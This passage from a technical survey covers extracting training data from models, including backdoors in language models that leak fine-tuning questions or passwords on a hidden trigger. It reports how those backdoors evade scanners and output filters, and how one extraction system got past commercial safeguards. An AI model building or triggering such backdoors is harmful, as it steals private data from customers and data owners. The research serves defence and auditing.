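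The researchers tested this on four commercial or open models and scored the results from 0 to 1 by how much of the text had the same words in the same order as the original. The average score on 15 copyrighted books was 0.258 for a single attempt and 0.366 after the system got past the services' safeguards, and the feedback raised it to 0.460. They recovered about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens from the first Harry Potter novel using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowing up to five wrong tokens in each. The best earlier method recovered 75.

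Feedback about the real text could in principle reveal its wording to the model. Duarte and colleagues checked this with five books published after the models' training data ended, and recovered at most one passage per book from any model. This is good evidence that the hints did not supply the wording. The system can help an author collect evidence, but the second model needs the original text to write the hints, so the system can't recover a text that its user doesn't already have, such as someone else's unpublished manuscript.

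### When a search finds nothing

Feedback brought no improvement for almost half of the passages that DeepSeek-V3 had not already reproduced well. The model may not have memorised these passages, as Duarte and colleagues suggest, or it may have needed a different prompt.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how much memorised text a model produces. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi and "pi is 3.14159" with 799. Carlini and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in the 273 memorised samples they had found with web prompts. They couldn't reliably reproduce any of them by sending the same prompt again, so a search can find a sample by luck without providing a dependable way to recover it. Nearly all the samples came back with high probability when they supplied the whole text up to the start of the memorised passage.

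They also looked for web links that one training document repeated many times. The medium-sized GPT-2 failed to produce four of these links in 10,000 attempts, but it could complete them when the researchers supplied a six-character code from each link and used beam search. Stopping after the 10,000 attempts would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model had not memorised those links. Researchers with access to a model's weights can search for better prompts systematically, as *Retracing the Past* (2025) does, but an outsider can't.

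A search can also produce memorised text that nobody recognises. The GPT-2 researchers confirmed only about 0.00001% of the training data as memorised, while tests that prompt models with their own training data often recover around 1%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, investigated the difference using nine open models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training data automatically for matches of at least 50 tokens. They found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings per model. They concluded that earlier searches had produced memorised text but mostly failed to recognise it. Recognising it is still a problem for anyone who can't see the training data.

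Cooper and colleagues therefore say that a failed extraction is not evidence that a text was absent from the training data. It can lower the chance that the model memorised the text, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find it if it was memorised. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has memorised a certain letter. If the search would find half of all memorised letters, a failure reduces the chance to 5.3%. If it would find only 1% of them, the chance is still 9.9%. Outsiders rarely know what share of memorised texts their search would find. Even if they could show that the model had not memorised the letter, the company might still have trained on it.

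Researchers have tried to estimate how much a model has memorised in total, including strings that no search has found. One method is the one ecologists use to count fish. They might catch and mark 100 fish, return them to the lake, and later catch another 100. If 20 of these have marks, the lake probably holds about 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 fish. Nasr and colleagues found that this method greatly underestimates the total for language models, because it assumes that every memorised string is equally easy to find. If a model often outputs 1,000 of its memorised strings and almost never outputs a million others, two searches will find the same 1,000 and the estimate will be 1,000.

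They had more success with the Good-Turing method, which uses the number of strings seen only once. If 300 of 1,000 memorised outputs have appeared just once, there is about a 30% chance that the next memorised output will be new. But this method also underestimates the total when the sample is small. From a billion tokens of output, they estimated that the largest GPT-Neo model had memorised at least 3.6 million different strings. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found over 30 million.

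These estimates are useful for comparing models. After a small number of queries, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights appeared to have memorised more than the largest GPT-Neo, but with more queries it began to repeat itself sooner, and its total was lower. An estimate of the total is of little use for judging whether a model has memorised a particular document. If a model has memorised 1% of its training data, the chance that it has memorised a particular medical note is not necessarily 1%, since a note that appeared once is much less likely to be memorised than a widely copied licence. A patient who has the note would learn more by prompting the model with the note's opening lines.

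## Models altered in training so that their data can be retrieved

An attacker who can interfere with training can choose what the model stores and which inputs will retrieve it, and so doesn't have to search for memorised samples afterwards. The attacker may tamper with the training data, the training software, or a base model that the victim downloads and fine-tunes.

Security researchers call a hidden function of this kind a backdoor, and the input that activates it a trigger. The backdoors in this section make a model return training data, whereas many others make it give wrong answers.

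### Storing data in labels

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a company that trains a classifier with someone else's software. The software's developer can't see the company's data or communicate with the software while it runs, but can query the finished classifier, which returns only a category.

The software adds artificial inputs to the training set and stores information in their labels. In a classifier that sorts faces into men and women, for example, "man" can stand for 0 and "woman" for 1. To store the bits 0110, the software creates four meaningless images and labels them man, woman, woman, man. The labels have no connection with the images, so the classifier can learn them only by memorising them. The author later generates the same four images, submits them in order and reads 0110 from the predicted labels.

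A photograph of 50 by 50 pixels in 16 shades of grey takes up 10,000 bits, so recovering it takes 10,000 queries if each answer gives one bit. Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces this way, using 170,000 artificial images, about three times the number of real ones. The classifier's accuracy at its normal task fell only from 97.4% to 96.9%. A classifier that identified 530 people could give more than one bit per answer, but storing 44 faces in it reduced its accuracy from 90.1% to 86.4%.

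Errors are harder to spot in text. The software stored each word as its 17-bit position in a word list, so one wrong bit gave a different word. In a recovered film review, "brave new girl" became "brave newton girl". The attacker gets no warning of such mistakes, because the classifier returns a category for every input, memorised or not. Extra bits for error correction might help, but Song and colleagues didn't test them.

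Song and colleagues also hid data directly in the weights, which an attacker can read only with white-box access. A company can erase one version by replacing the last digits of every weight with random ones, and other versions give the weights an unusual distribution. The label method leaves the weights looking normal, because the training is normal. Song and colleagues advise companies to inspect the training code, but they warn that an inspector may miss the problem, since developers routinely add altered images to training sets. Inspecting the added images might work better, because in the version that Song and colleagues found very effective, all but a few pixels were black.

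### The memory backdoor

Luzon and colleagues' memory backdoor extracts far more data from each query by using all of a classifier's scores, or logits. With 100 categories, the classifier returns 100 logits, which serve as the pixel values of a 10-by-10 image patch in one colour channel.

Each entry in the secret index is four numbers specifying a category, an image within that category, a patch and a colour. A fixed rule turns each entry into an artificial input image that serves as a trigger, so the attacker can produce every trigger without having seen the training data. For the small photographs in CIFAR-100, retrieving an image takes 27 queries, one for each of nine patches in each of three colours. Unlike the Transpose Attack of Amit and colleagues, this method requires no access to the weights.

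The model has to learn two tasks with the same weights, so the attacker adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = C(f(x), y) + λ · M(f(t), p).

The first term is the usual penalty for misclassifying a real image x with label y. In the second, t is the artificial input for an index entry and p is the patch stored under that entry. M adds up the absolute and squared differences between the pixels in p and the numbers the model returns. The attacker chooses λ, the weight given to the second task. Luzon and colleagues used 100.

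The table shows their results on CIFAR-100. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and patterns of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Type of model | Images stored | Structural similarity | Accuracy with backdoor | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 100 | 0.827 | 0.615 | 0.611 |
| VGG-16, another convolutional network | 200 | 0.719 | 0.633 | 0.652 |
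| Vision transformer | 2,000 | 0.977 | 0.619 | 0.714 |
| Vision transformer | 5,000 | 0.915 | 0.622 | 0.714 |
| Vision transformer | 12,000 | about 0.74 | 0.613 | 0.714 |

The vision transformer stored by far the most, but its accuracy fell by more than nine percentage points. The drop was about the same for 2,000 images as for 12,000, so most of it seems to come from learning the second task at all. A company would notice the drop if it had already trained a clean model on the same data, but otherwise it might assume that the task was hard.

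Retrieving 5,000 images takes 135,000 queries. It also requires all the logits, or probabilities from which the attacker can estimate them, so a service that returns only the top category would block this version of the attack. Models that output whole images are more exposed. Luzon and colleagues stored an entire set of about 3,000 brain scans in a model that marks regions of a scan, which reduced the model's performance by 4.2%.

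They also fine-tuned a language model with 783 million weights, adding index entries and the texts assigned to them to every batch. They could then retrieve each text with a single query. When they stored 10,000 samples of computer code, another language model judged that 96% were retrieved correctly. The paper describes this as a test of whether the code did the same thing, but they asked the judge only whether the two pieces of code were similar enough. The figure therefore doesn't show that 96% were exact copies, or even that they would run.

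The model reproduced ordinary instructions and answers much less accurately. Luzon and colleagues scored these by similarity of meaning and counted scores above 0.9 as nearly perfect. Only 20% of texts scored that high when the model stored 1,000, and 27% when it stored 5,000. Lack of space was probably not the problem, since the rate rose with the number of texts. Even with 5,000 texts, more than 60% scored below 0.5, the researchers' threshold for a good reconstruction.

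### Whether a clear picture must be real

When Luzon and colleagues requested images under index numbers they had never assigned, the image models returned noise. They infer that a clear picture must be authentic stored data, not something the model made up, though they concede that there is "no *absolute* guarantee". An attacker can also use the noise to find where the index ends.

The noise test can show that an entry is in use, but not that the recovered picture matches the sample stored there. When the researchers tried to store too many digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the model began to return the average digit of each category. As the number of recovered digits increased, a separate classifier recognized them more easily, even though they became less like the originals. An attacker could therefore retrieve a legible digit that matches no sample in the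 training data.

The loss function helps to explain the averages. Suppose a model returns the same image for two index entries, and a pixel is 0 in one original and 1 in the other. If the model returns 0 or 1 for that pixel, the squared errors for the two images add up to 1. If it returns 0.5, they add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training therefore favours the average, which matches neither image. It would be a warning sign if several entries in a category returned almost the same picture.

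The argument is even weaker for language models. There is no reason to expect an image classifier to produce a picture for an unused entry, but a language model can write fluent text in response to almost anything. The attacker can use the one-to-one link between entries and texts to identify which sample should come back, but not to check whether the model has returned that sample or a plausible substitute.

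### Detecting the queries

Luzon and colleagues propose detecting their own attack by measuring entropy, which here means the variation among the values in an image or a list of scores. Their most effective triggers are mostly black and so have unusually low entropy. Measuring the entropy of the inputs separated these triggers perfectly from ordinary photographs.

They also tested a less conspicuous trigger hidden in an ordinary photograph. The input check detected inputs with this trigger little better than chance, but a check on the model's outputs caught nearly all of them, because a patch of an image doesn't look like normal category scores. Hiding the trigger also reduced the quality of the retrieved images. With 5,000 images in the vision transformer, structural similarity dropped from 0.915 to 0.592.

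The output check flags any output whose entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. If the entropy of ordinary outputs followed a bell curve, the check would also flag about 1.2% of innocent queries. A company could reduce these false alarms by looking for customers who are flagged repeatedly, since stealing one image requires 27 queries. For language models, the researchers recommend removing random-looking strings from prompts. They expect future attackers to find triggers that these defenses would miss.

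The later conference version is set in federated learning, where privacy depends on "training-code integrity & honest orchestration", according to the slides by Luzon and colleagues. A participant that keeps its data local is still at risk if it runs whatever training code the server sends.

### Recovering a customer's fine-tuning data

The memory backdoor requires tampering with the training run that uses the private data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the supplier of a base model can recover a customer's data without tampering with that run. The customer downloads the model, fine-tunes it privately on pairs of questions and answers, and offers the result as a service. The supplier then uses the service to recover the questions, which the paper calls queries. These can be worth more than the answers, because someone with a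 good question can often get an answer from another model.

Before publishing the base model, the supplier trains it to respond to a special instruction. The instruction names an opening word, such as "What", and the model learns to reply with a question from its training data that begins with that word. At first, it returns the supplier's own questions. The customer's fine-tuning makes different questions probable, but the model still responds to the instruction with questions it was trained on. It now returns the customer's questions, more than 99% of which were not in the supplier's data.

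Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the probabilities the model gave for the word after "Please" when answering the instruction with those it had learned for users' questions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

The attack works only if fine-tuning trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. This happens when the training program calculates its loss over the whole text rather than over the answer alone. Several popular programs did this by default, including the version of Hugging Face's training library used in these experiments.

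To measure the difference, the researchers compared each output with the training question that shared the longest opening with it. If the shared opening has p tokens, the training question x tokens and the output r tokens, the match ratio is

2p / (x + r).

If an output and a question are each 20 tokens long and agree for the first ten, their match ratio is 0.5. For one model with 7 billion weights, the average ratio was 0.298 when the loss included the questions and 0.052 when it didn't. An untampered model that had learned the questions scored 0.134. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory, but leaving the questions out of the loss looks like a simple and effective one, though it doesn't protect the answers, which the model still has to learn.

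### How many of the recovered questions are real

Zhang and colleagues tested four base models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, on two sets of 5,000 fine-tuning samples. When the supplier didn't know the opening words and had to try common ones, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions exactly. The attack used 2,000 outputs for each opening word that seemed genuine, so trying 50 words could take 100,000 queries.

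The best rate, 94.9%, came from a more favourable test, in which the supplier knew every opening word and how many questions began with each. The supplier took 200 outputs per question, a million in total.

The supplier had some help even in the first test. The list of common opening words came from three public collections, and one of these was also the source of a test set. The 30 most common opening words in the other two collections covered 63.6% of the questions in that test set and 44.3% in the other test set, which contained many questions about finance. A supplier who knew the customer's field could make a better list.

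These recovery rates count a question as recovered if it appears anywhere among the outputs, no matter how many false questions appear with it. A rate of 76.3% means 3,815 real questions, which could be scattered among 100,000 or more outputs, many of them duplicates. The supplier has to decide which outputs are real questions without the customer's data to check them against.

The attack provides two clues. One is repetition, as in the searches for memorised images and DNA. The other is a trained refusal. Before publishing the base model, the supplier teaches it to say that it has seen no such question when the requested opening word is absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues combined the clues in a score for each opening word:

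score = 0.6 × (share of outputs that aren't refusals) + 0.4 × (share taken by the most common output).

They accepted a word if its score was above 0.6. If 2 of 100 outputs are refusals and the most common output appears 6 times, the score is 0.588 + 0.024 = 0.612, so the word passes. With 5 refusals, the score would be 0.594 and the word would fail. A word that produces no refusals always passes, no matter how little the outputs repeat.

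The test used 100 opening words that occurred in the customer's data and 100 that didn't, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The tampered models' accuracy was between 73% and 82% on the general data and between 67.5% and 75.5% on the finance data. It was typically above 90% for the most frequent words. For one model, accuracy was 71% using repetition alone, 74.5% using refusals alone, and 79% using both.

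These error rates are for opening words only. Knowing that some of the customer's questions start with "What" doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular "What" question is real. Even when the researchers supplied the correct opening words, the average match ratio for the tampered models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5. Outputs usually diverged from the real question near the beginning, and the rest could still read naturally. A supplier could keep only the outputs that appear many times, but would lose genuine questions that the model rarely produced.

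### What a customer can do about it

A customer might test a base model by asking it, in various ways, to repeat its training data. One such request, made after fine-tuning, recovered 26.7% of the questions from a tampered model and 4.6% from a clean one, a difference that a careful customer would notice. But when the supplier had used a meaningless phrase as the trigger, the same request recovered only 6.2%, while the real trigger recovered 35.9%.

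More fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor, and it generally made recovery more accurate because the model learned the customer's questions better. Adding examples of refusing harmful requests to the fine-tuning data also did little to prevent recovery. It made one model refuse the supplier's instruction more often, but the researchers could discard the refusals and ask again.

Differential privacy stopped the attack but made the model much less accurate. In a test on mathematics problems, the average match ratio fell from 0.509 to 0.013 even with ε = 100, a very loose setting. But accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0% to 4.6%, and training took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. Stricter settings reduced accuracy further, to between 1.2% and 3.6%.

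### Data traps

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) also alter a base model before the victim fine-tunes it, but they make the weights record individual inputs. They build nodes that respond to very few inputs. When a node responds to an input, the resulting training step writes that input into the node's weights and switches the node off, so later steps can't overwrite it.

A node with two inputs shows how this works. Let its weights be 1 and 2 and its bias, a constant added to the total, be −2. For the input (0.5, 0.9), the total is 0.5 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.3. This is positive, so the node switches on. Training then subtracts a multiple of the input from the weights and the same multiple of 1 from the bias. If the multiple is 100, the weights become −49 and −88 and the bias becomes −102. Someone who knows the original values can calculate the changes and divide:

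(−50, −90) / −100 = (0.5, 0.9).

That is the exact input. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values often do, the new total is always negative and the node stays off for the rest of training.

The trap can fail in two ways. If the model classifies the captured input correctly, the change goes in the wrong direction and the node stays open. The chance of this is about one in the number of categories, so with ten categories about 90% of traps should close. If two inputs in the same batch set off the same trap, the attacker recovers a mixture of them, which raises the same question of authenticity as the averaged digits. The "guaranteed success" that Feng and Tramèr describe is therefore a high probability under suitable conditions.

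With access to the weights, the researchers recovered most of the inputs from 64 traps in a simple image classifier almost perfectly. They also recovered dozens of inputs from image and text transformers. One recovered question read "which two states enclose chesapeake bay?ruplets??". The stray characters at the end probably came from other inputs that the trap caught later. The altered transformers were less accurate than the originals, and traps that stayed open could ruin a model completely. The reported results come from runs where this didn't happen.

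### Reading a trap through queries

Feng and Tramèr's query-only version locates the points where a trapped node switches on, much as other attacks recover weights from the bends in a network's output. In the two-input example, the attacker sets the second input to zero and varies the first. The node switches on when the first input falls below −102/49, or about −2.08. With the first input set to zero instead, the node switches on when the second falls below −102/88, or about −1.16. Dividing −1 by each of these thresholds gives (0.48, 0.86), close to the captured input of (0.5, 0.9).

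The researchers recovered a colour photograph from a simple network in this way with fewer than 10,000 queries, or about three for each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers. But the attacker must be able to send arbitrary numbers, including values like −2.08 that no photograph contains, and see numerical scores in return. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would block such inputs. Customers of a language model can send only tokens, and Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of attack impractical against language models.

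A different backdoor from the same paper lets an attacker determine whether the victim trained on a sample that the attacker already has. The attacker builds a node that responds only to that sample, so the node's outgoing weights change only if the victim trains on it. After fine-tuning, the attacker submits the sample and checks whether the scores have changed sharply. This membership test was right every time, but it recovers no new data, and the attacker has to choose the sample before the victim starts training.

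The same backdoor exposes a weakness in loose differential privacy. Feng and Tramèr's attack revealed almost as much as the theoretical limit allows, whereas developers often accept values of ε above 8 because they expect real attacks to reveal much less. Zhang and colleagues' result at ε = 100 is consistent with this, because extracting whole questions is much harder than detecting one chosen sample. A customer who doesn't trust the base model therefore can't rely on a loose setting just because it stops extraction.

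### Secrets that come with a check code

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) addressed authenticity more directly in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. They considered a supplier who publishes a base model with the code needed to run it. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, require such code. When a customer fine-tunes the model, a hidden part of the code looks for strings such as passwords and access keys, and trains the model to return each one under a numbered entry.

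The model also stores a check code calculated from the secret, much as the last digit of a bank card number is calculated from the others. After retrieving a secret, the supplier recalculates the code and compares it with the stored one. If the code has 16 bits, an invented secret has about one chance in 65,536 of passing. The check also catches a single wrong character, which the noise test for images can't do.

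Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three sets of fine-tuning data. They recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the secrets, counting a success only when both the secret and its code were exactly right, while performance on the model's normal task fell by less than 3%. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of these secrets, because random strings have no typical opening words. However, the success rate of Li and colleagues' method dropped to 67% for a model with 3 billion weights when secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens instead of 0.37%.

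The paper reports a "false positive rate" of up to 2.72% for the check, but explains that in these cases the model reproduced a real secret but not its correct code, so the check rejected it. No invented secret passed. A valid code is therefore strong evidence to the supplier that a secret is real, but it would not convince anyone else by itself, because someone who knows the formula can calculate a valid code for any string.

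The tampering was difficult to detect. Four code security scanners missed it, as did 30 reviews by two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The training loss shown to the customer looked normal. A filter on the service's outputs blocked most of the secrets until the researchers disguised them. Differential privacy with ε = 4 reduced the success rate to zero, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and malicious code could turn it off.

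Li and colleagues say the most direct defence is to stop running suppliers' code by default. They also recommend removing passwords and keys from the data before training. A customer who must run the code could have an expert trace by hand what it does with the data, or monitor how much each layer of the model changes during training.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

A customer who tests a model for backdoors usually has to find a trigger that only the attacker knows. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that corrects users who suggest a wrong answer, but agrees with them if a certain phrase comes first. The customer cannot infer the phrase from the model's ordinary behaviour. A three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have 1.25 × 10^14 possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

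*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) nevertheless looks for backdoors through queries alone. It notes that people who download a model typically can't inspect its training data or compare it with the original weights. They do have the downloaded weights, and a trigger can leave readable traces there, as the title of the first paper indicates, though some triggers may not. Li and colleagues used their own model's gradients to search for a working trigger and found none in 500 steps.

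Limiting queries can slow retrieval even when nobody has found the trigger, but how much depends on the attack. At 1,000 queries a day, retrieving Song and colleagues' 17 faces would take 170 days, Luzon and colleagues' 5,000 images 135 days, and Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 outputs 100 days. Li and colleagues' attack needs about one query per secret, so a thief could collect several hundred passwords on the first day.

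## What makes a recovered sample authentic

Li and colleagues' check code lets a supplier verify that a recovered password is exactly right. Most recovered samples come without such a check, and many are only partly right, so someone has to decide how close a match must be to count as authentic.

### Degrees of authenticity

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a note that reads "Anna Berg, born 4 May 1961, takes 20 mg of simvastatin daily", and an outsider tries to recover the note.

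| Degree | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same note, character for character |
| Near-duplicate | The same note with small differences, such as "04/05/1961" for the date |
| Composite | Anna Berg's name and date of birth with another patient's medicine |
| Class average | A typical note with the commonest medicine and dose, or, for images, a blend of many pictures |
| Plausible invention | A convincing note that matches no patient |

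A similarity score will not always rank errors in a recovered sample by how much they matter. Changing a dose in the note from 20 mg to 200 mg takes one edit and could harm someone who relied on it, while rewriting the date takes six edits and changes nothing important.

The news article in which GPT-2 named the wrong killer was a composite. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a similar case, in which a chatbot mixed up a longtime court reporter with the cases he had covered and described him as a criminal.

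Invented records can easily outnumber real ones. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) tested a method that reconstructs individual census records from published statistics. The method produced between 4 and 48 times as many non-existent types of record as there were types in the real data. Even if it had also found every real type, only 2% to 20% of the types it produced would have been real. The results were worst for rare records, since a rare type in the reconstructions almost never existed in the census data. This matters for privacy because people with unusual records are the easiest to identify.

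### True, trained on, or taken from one document

A recovered sample is authentic if it was in the training set. People often confuse this with two other claims, that the sample's content is true and that the model learned it from one particular document. If a model was trained on a libellous web page and repeats it word for word, the sample is authentic even though its content is false.

| Case | True? | In the training set? | From the document in question? |
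|---|---|---|---|
| A work email address that the model guessed | Yes | No | No |
| A famous line from a novel, learned from reviews | Quoted correctly | Yes | No |
| A libel copied from a web page | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Mostly false | Unknown | No known source |

Anna Berg's email address is easy to guess if her employer forms every address from the employee's first name and surname. A message sent to the address will reach her, but that doesn't show that the address was in the model's training data.

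The line from the novel was in the training set, but the novel may not have been, since the line could have come from a review, for example. This becomes less likely as the model reproduces more of the book, because reviewers seldom quote whole chapters. Wording peculiar to one version can also help identify the source. For example, researchers found a line about Sirius's bike only in older printings of Harry Potter.

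Holmen's case is the most difficult. Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the story was right that he comes from Trondheim and has three sons. In March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. The complaint adds that the age gap between the boys in the story was very close to the real one.

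These details may have come from training data about Holmen, but the complaint doesn't identify any, and the model may have guessed them by luck. Suppose a model inventing a stranger's life has a one-in-20 chance of naming the right town and a one-in-50 chance of getting the children right. Both would be right for one person in 1,000. If 100,000 people asked about themselves, about 100 would find both details correct, and those people would be the most likely to report it.

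The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so it doesn't depend on where the details came from. It asks the regulator to fine OpenAI and make it delete the output and correct the model. The Irish regulator has taken over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026. According to heise online, ChatGPT stopped producing the story once it could search the web, but that doesn't show whether the underlying model would still produce it.

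### Completing text after its removal from the training data

The usual test of whether a text was in a training set is whether it shares at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with the training data. Developers choose different lengths. Meta used eight tokens when it checked Llama 3's training data for test questions, while OpenAI used 50 characters for GPT-4.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this definition in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) by removing text from a training set and retraining from scratch. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 sequences. The researchers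 deleted these sequences from the data, trained a new model and repeated the test.

| What they deleted | Share of all training tokens deleted | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40.07% |
| Passages sharing a run of 20 tokens | 0.6% | 7.96% |
| Passages sharing a run of 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.59% |
| Passages sharing a run of 5 tokens | 31% | 1.09% |

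After exact deletion, the new model could still complete about 60,700 sequences that no longer appeared in its training data. The results for the other models were similar.

Near-duplicates explain many of these completions. One deleted sequence introduced and quoted the US Sixth Amendment. Other pages in the data quoted it with different capitalization or missing words, so exact deletion missed them, and the model learned the amendment from those pages. Other sequences came from templated pages, such as hundreds of pages about family names that differ only in the name.

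Sequences that survived the strictest deletion mostly followed a pattern, such as the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet or a list of numbered exam questions. Liu and colleagues found no case in which the model had written something original that happened to match a deleted text. However, because the search took so much computation, they looked for near-duplicates in the training data for only six randomly chosen sequences, and found some for all six.

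The 40% figure applies only to sequences that the first model could already complete. All of them came from the openings of web pages, where templates are common. Most people would also say that a model trained on a slightly different copy of a text had trained on that text. For these reasons, the figure doesn't mean that 40% of apparent extractions are false.

Choosing n is the harder problem. A large n misses near-duplicates, while a small n produces too many matches. The deleted sequences made up about 0.02% of the training data, yet 31% of the data was in passages that shared at least one run of five tokens with them. Under a five-token definition, an unpublished letter containing "I look forward to hearing" would almost certainly count as a member of any large training set.

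### Training on scrambled copies

Liu and colleagues also trained models to complete texts that shared no long n-gram with the training data. They chose texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They then fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 altered copies of each text.

One method replaced different tokens in each copy of a text with random ones. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The cat river on seven mat" in one copy and "Green cat sat lamp the mat" in another. If the method replaces half the tokens in each of 2,000 copies, about 1,000 copies still have the correct token in any given position. The rest have random tokens there, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular wrong token is unlikely to appear even once. The correct token is therefore by far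 the most common in each position, although no copy contains a long unbroken stretch of the correct text. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete a text word for word from copies like these.

Randomly switching the case of letters also worked well, because it changes how the text divides into tokens. Cutting the text into short pieces and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long, and worked for only some models at 100 tokens. Larger models generally did better.

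In the ordinary sense, these models had seen the text, since every altered copy came from it. Yet a dishonest developer could train on scrambled copies of an article and truthfully report that the training data shared no n-gram with it. The deletion experiment also implies that when an honest developer deletes an author's article and retrains, the model may still reproduce passages that other pages quote.

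Completion is still good evidence of training in ordinary cases. Liu (2025) calls it strong evidence in a conference talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, because near-duplicates or simple patterns explained the exceptions. Simple patterns are unlikely to explain the completion of a long, distinctive text, so the model probably trained on that exact text or something very close to it.

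### Mistaking a neighbour for the sample

Membership tests can also mistake similar samples for training samples. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an imaginary trial in which an investigator uses such a test to show that a company trained a model on private images. The company responds with similar images that it definitely didn't use, such as photographs taken after the training. If the test also classifies these as training images, the judge has good reason to distrust it.

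The experiments used small image classifiers and five membership tests. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the similar images were unseen images from another public collection that most resembled the training images a test had identified. One test had a false positive rate of 0.003% on ordinary unseen images and about 5.5% on the similar ones, which is 1,842 times higher. With two other tests, the rate rose 32-fold and 385-fold. Generating similar images or slightly altering unseen ones also caused many more errors, in a few cases several thousand times as many.

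A classifier converts an image into an internal list of numbers before choosing a category. If two images produce nearly the same list, they also get nearly the same scores, so a test that relies on those scores can't separate them. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests detect a group of similar images that the model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which image in the group it trained on.

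Testing whether a sample was in a model's training data is comparable to matching a bullet to a gun. When the right gun was always among the candidates, examiners had a false positive rate of 0.02%. In a similar study where the right gun could be missing, the rate was 1.5%. A membership test likewise needs to include convincing alternatives. If a photographer claims that a company used her picture of a famous statue, the test should also include other people's pictures of the statue from the same angle.

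These classifiers had overfitted badly. The one in the example was right on 97% of its training images and 58% of new ones, so the error rates may not apply to large modern models. The confusion is also harmless for some purposes. For example, someone who wants to know whether a face recognition company used any of their photographs doesn't need to identify which one.

### Faces that only a classifier recognises

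Researchers can also wrongly conclude that their own attacks succeeded. In model inversion, they usually run each artificial face through a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model, and count a success if the classifier labels the face as the intended person.

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh et al., 2025) found that the second classifier often accepts faces that look nothing like the target. It accepted between 74% and 98% of reconstructions that did not show the right person, depending on the setup, but less than 1% of random photographs of other people. An image adjusted so that one classifier accepts it can pick up features that affect classifiers but mean nothing to people, and a second classifier trained on the same data tends to respond to the same features.

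They then re-scored 27 attack setups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model that had not been trained on the same task. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini had accepted 93.8% of the matches and 4.4% of the mismatches.

In one setup, the usual scoring by a second classifier gave a success rate of 91.39%, while scoring by Gemini gave 28.37%. Out of 1,000 reconstructions, Gemini would accept about 284 and reject the other 716. The second classifier would accept 268 of those 284, but also 645 of the 716, so about 70% of its reported successes would be wrong. In another setup, where the attack had learned from works of art how to draw faces, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 1.56% under Gemini's scoring. No setup reached 80% under Gemini's scoring,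 although several had reported more than 90%.

Gemini's errors on real photographs are too small to explain such gaps, though it may make more mistakes on artificial faces. Even the reconstructions it accepted may only resemble the right person and not be copies of training photographs.

### Defining reconstruction formally

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, doubt that a single definition can cover every case. They leave the standard of matching open, as a relation R. If S is the training set and z is the attacker's output, R(S, z) = 1 means z counts as a valid reconstruction of something in S. R might require identical text for one purpose and one close picture among 100 attempts for another.

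A match can still be trivial. If every large image collection contains the Mona Lisa, an attacker can produce a copy without using the model. Earlier definitions, including one by Balle and colleagues, try to exclude such matches by comparing the attacker with someone who always makes the best fixed guess. But guessing the Mona Lisa succeeds every time, and no attack can do better than 100%, so such a definition would not count even the recovery of a private person's photograph as an attack.

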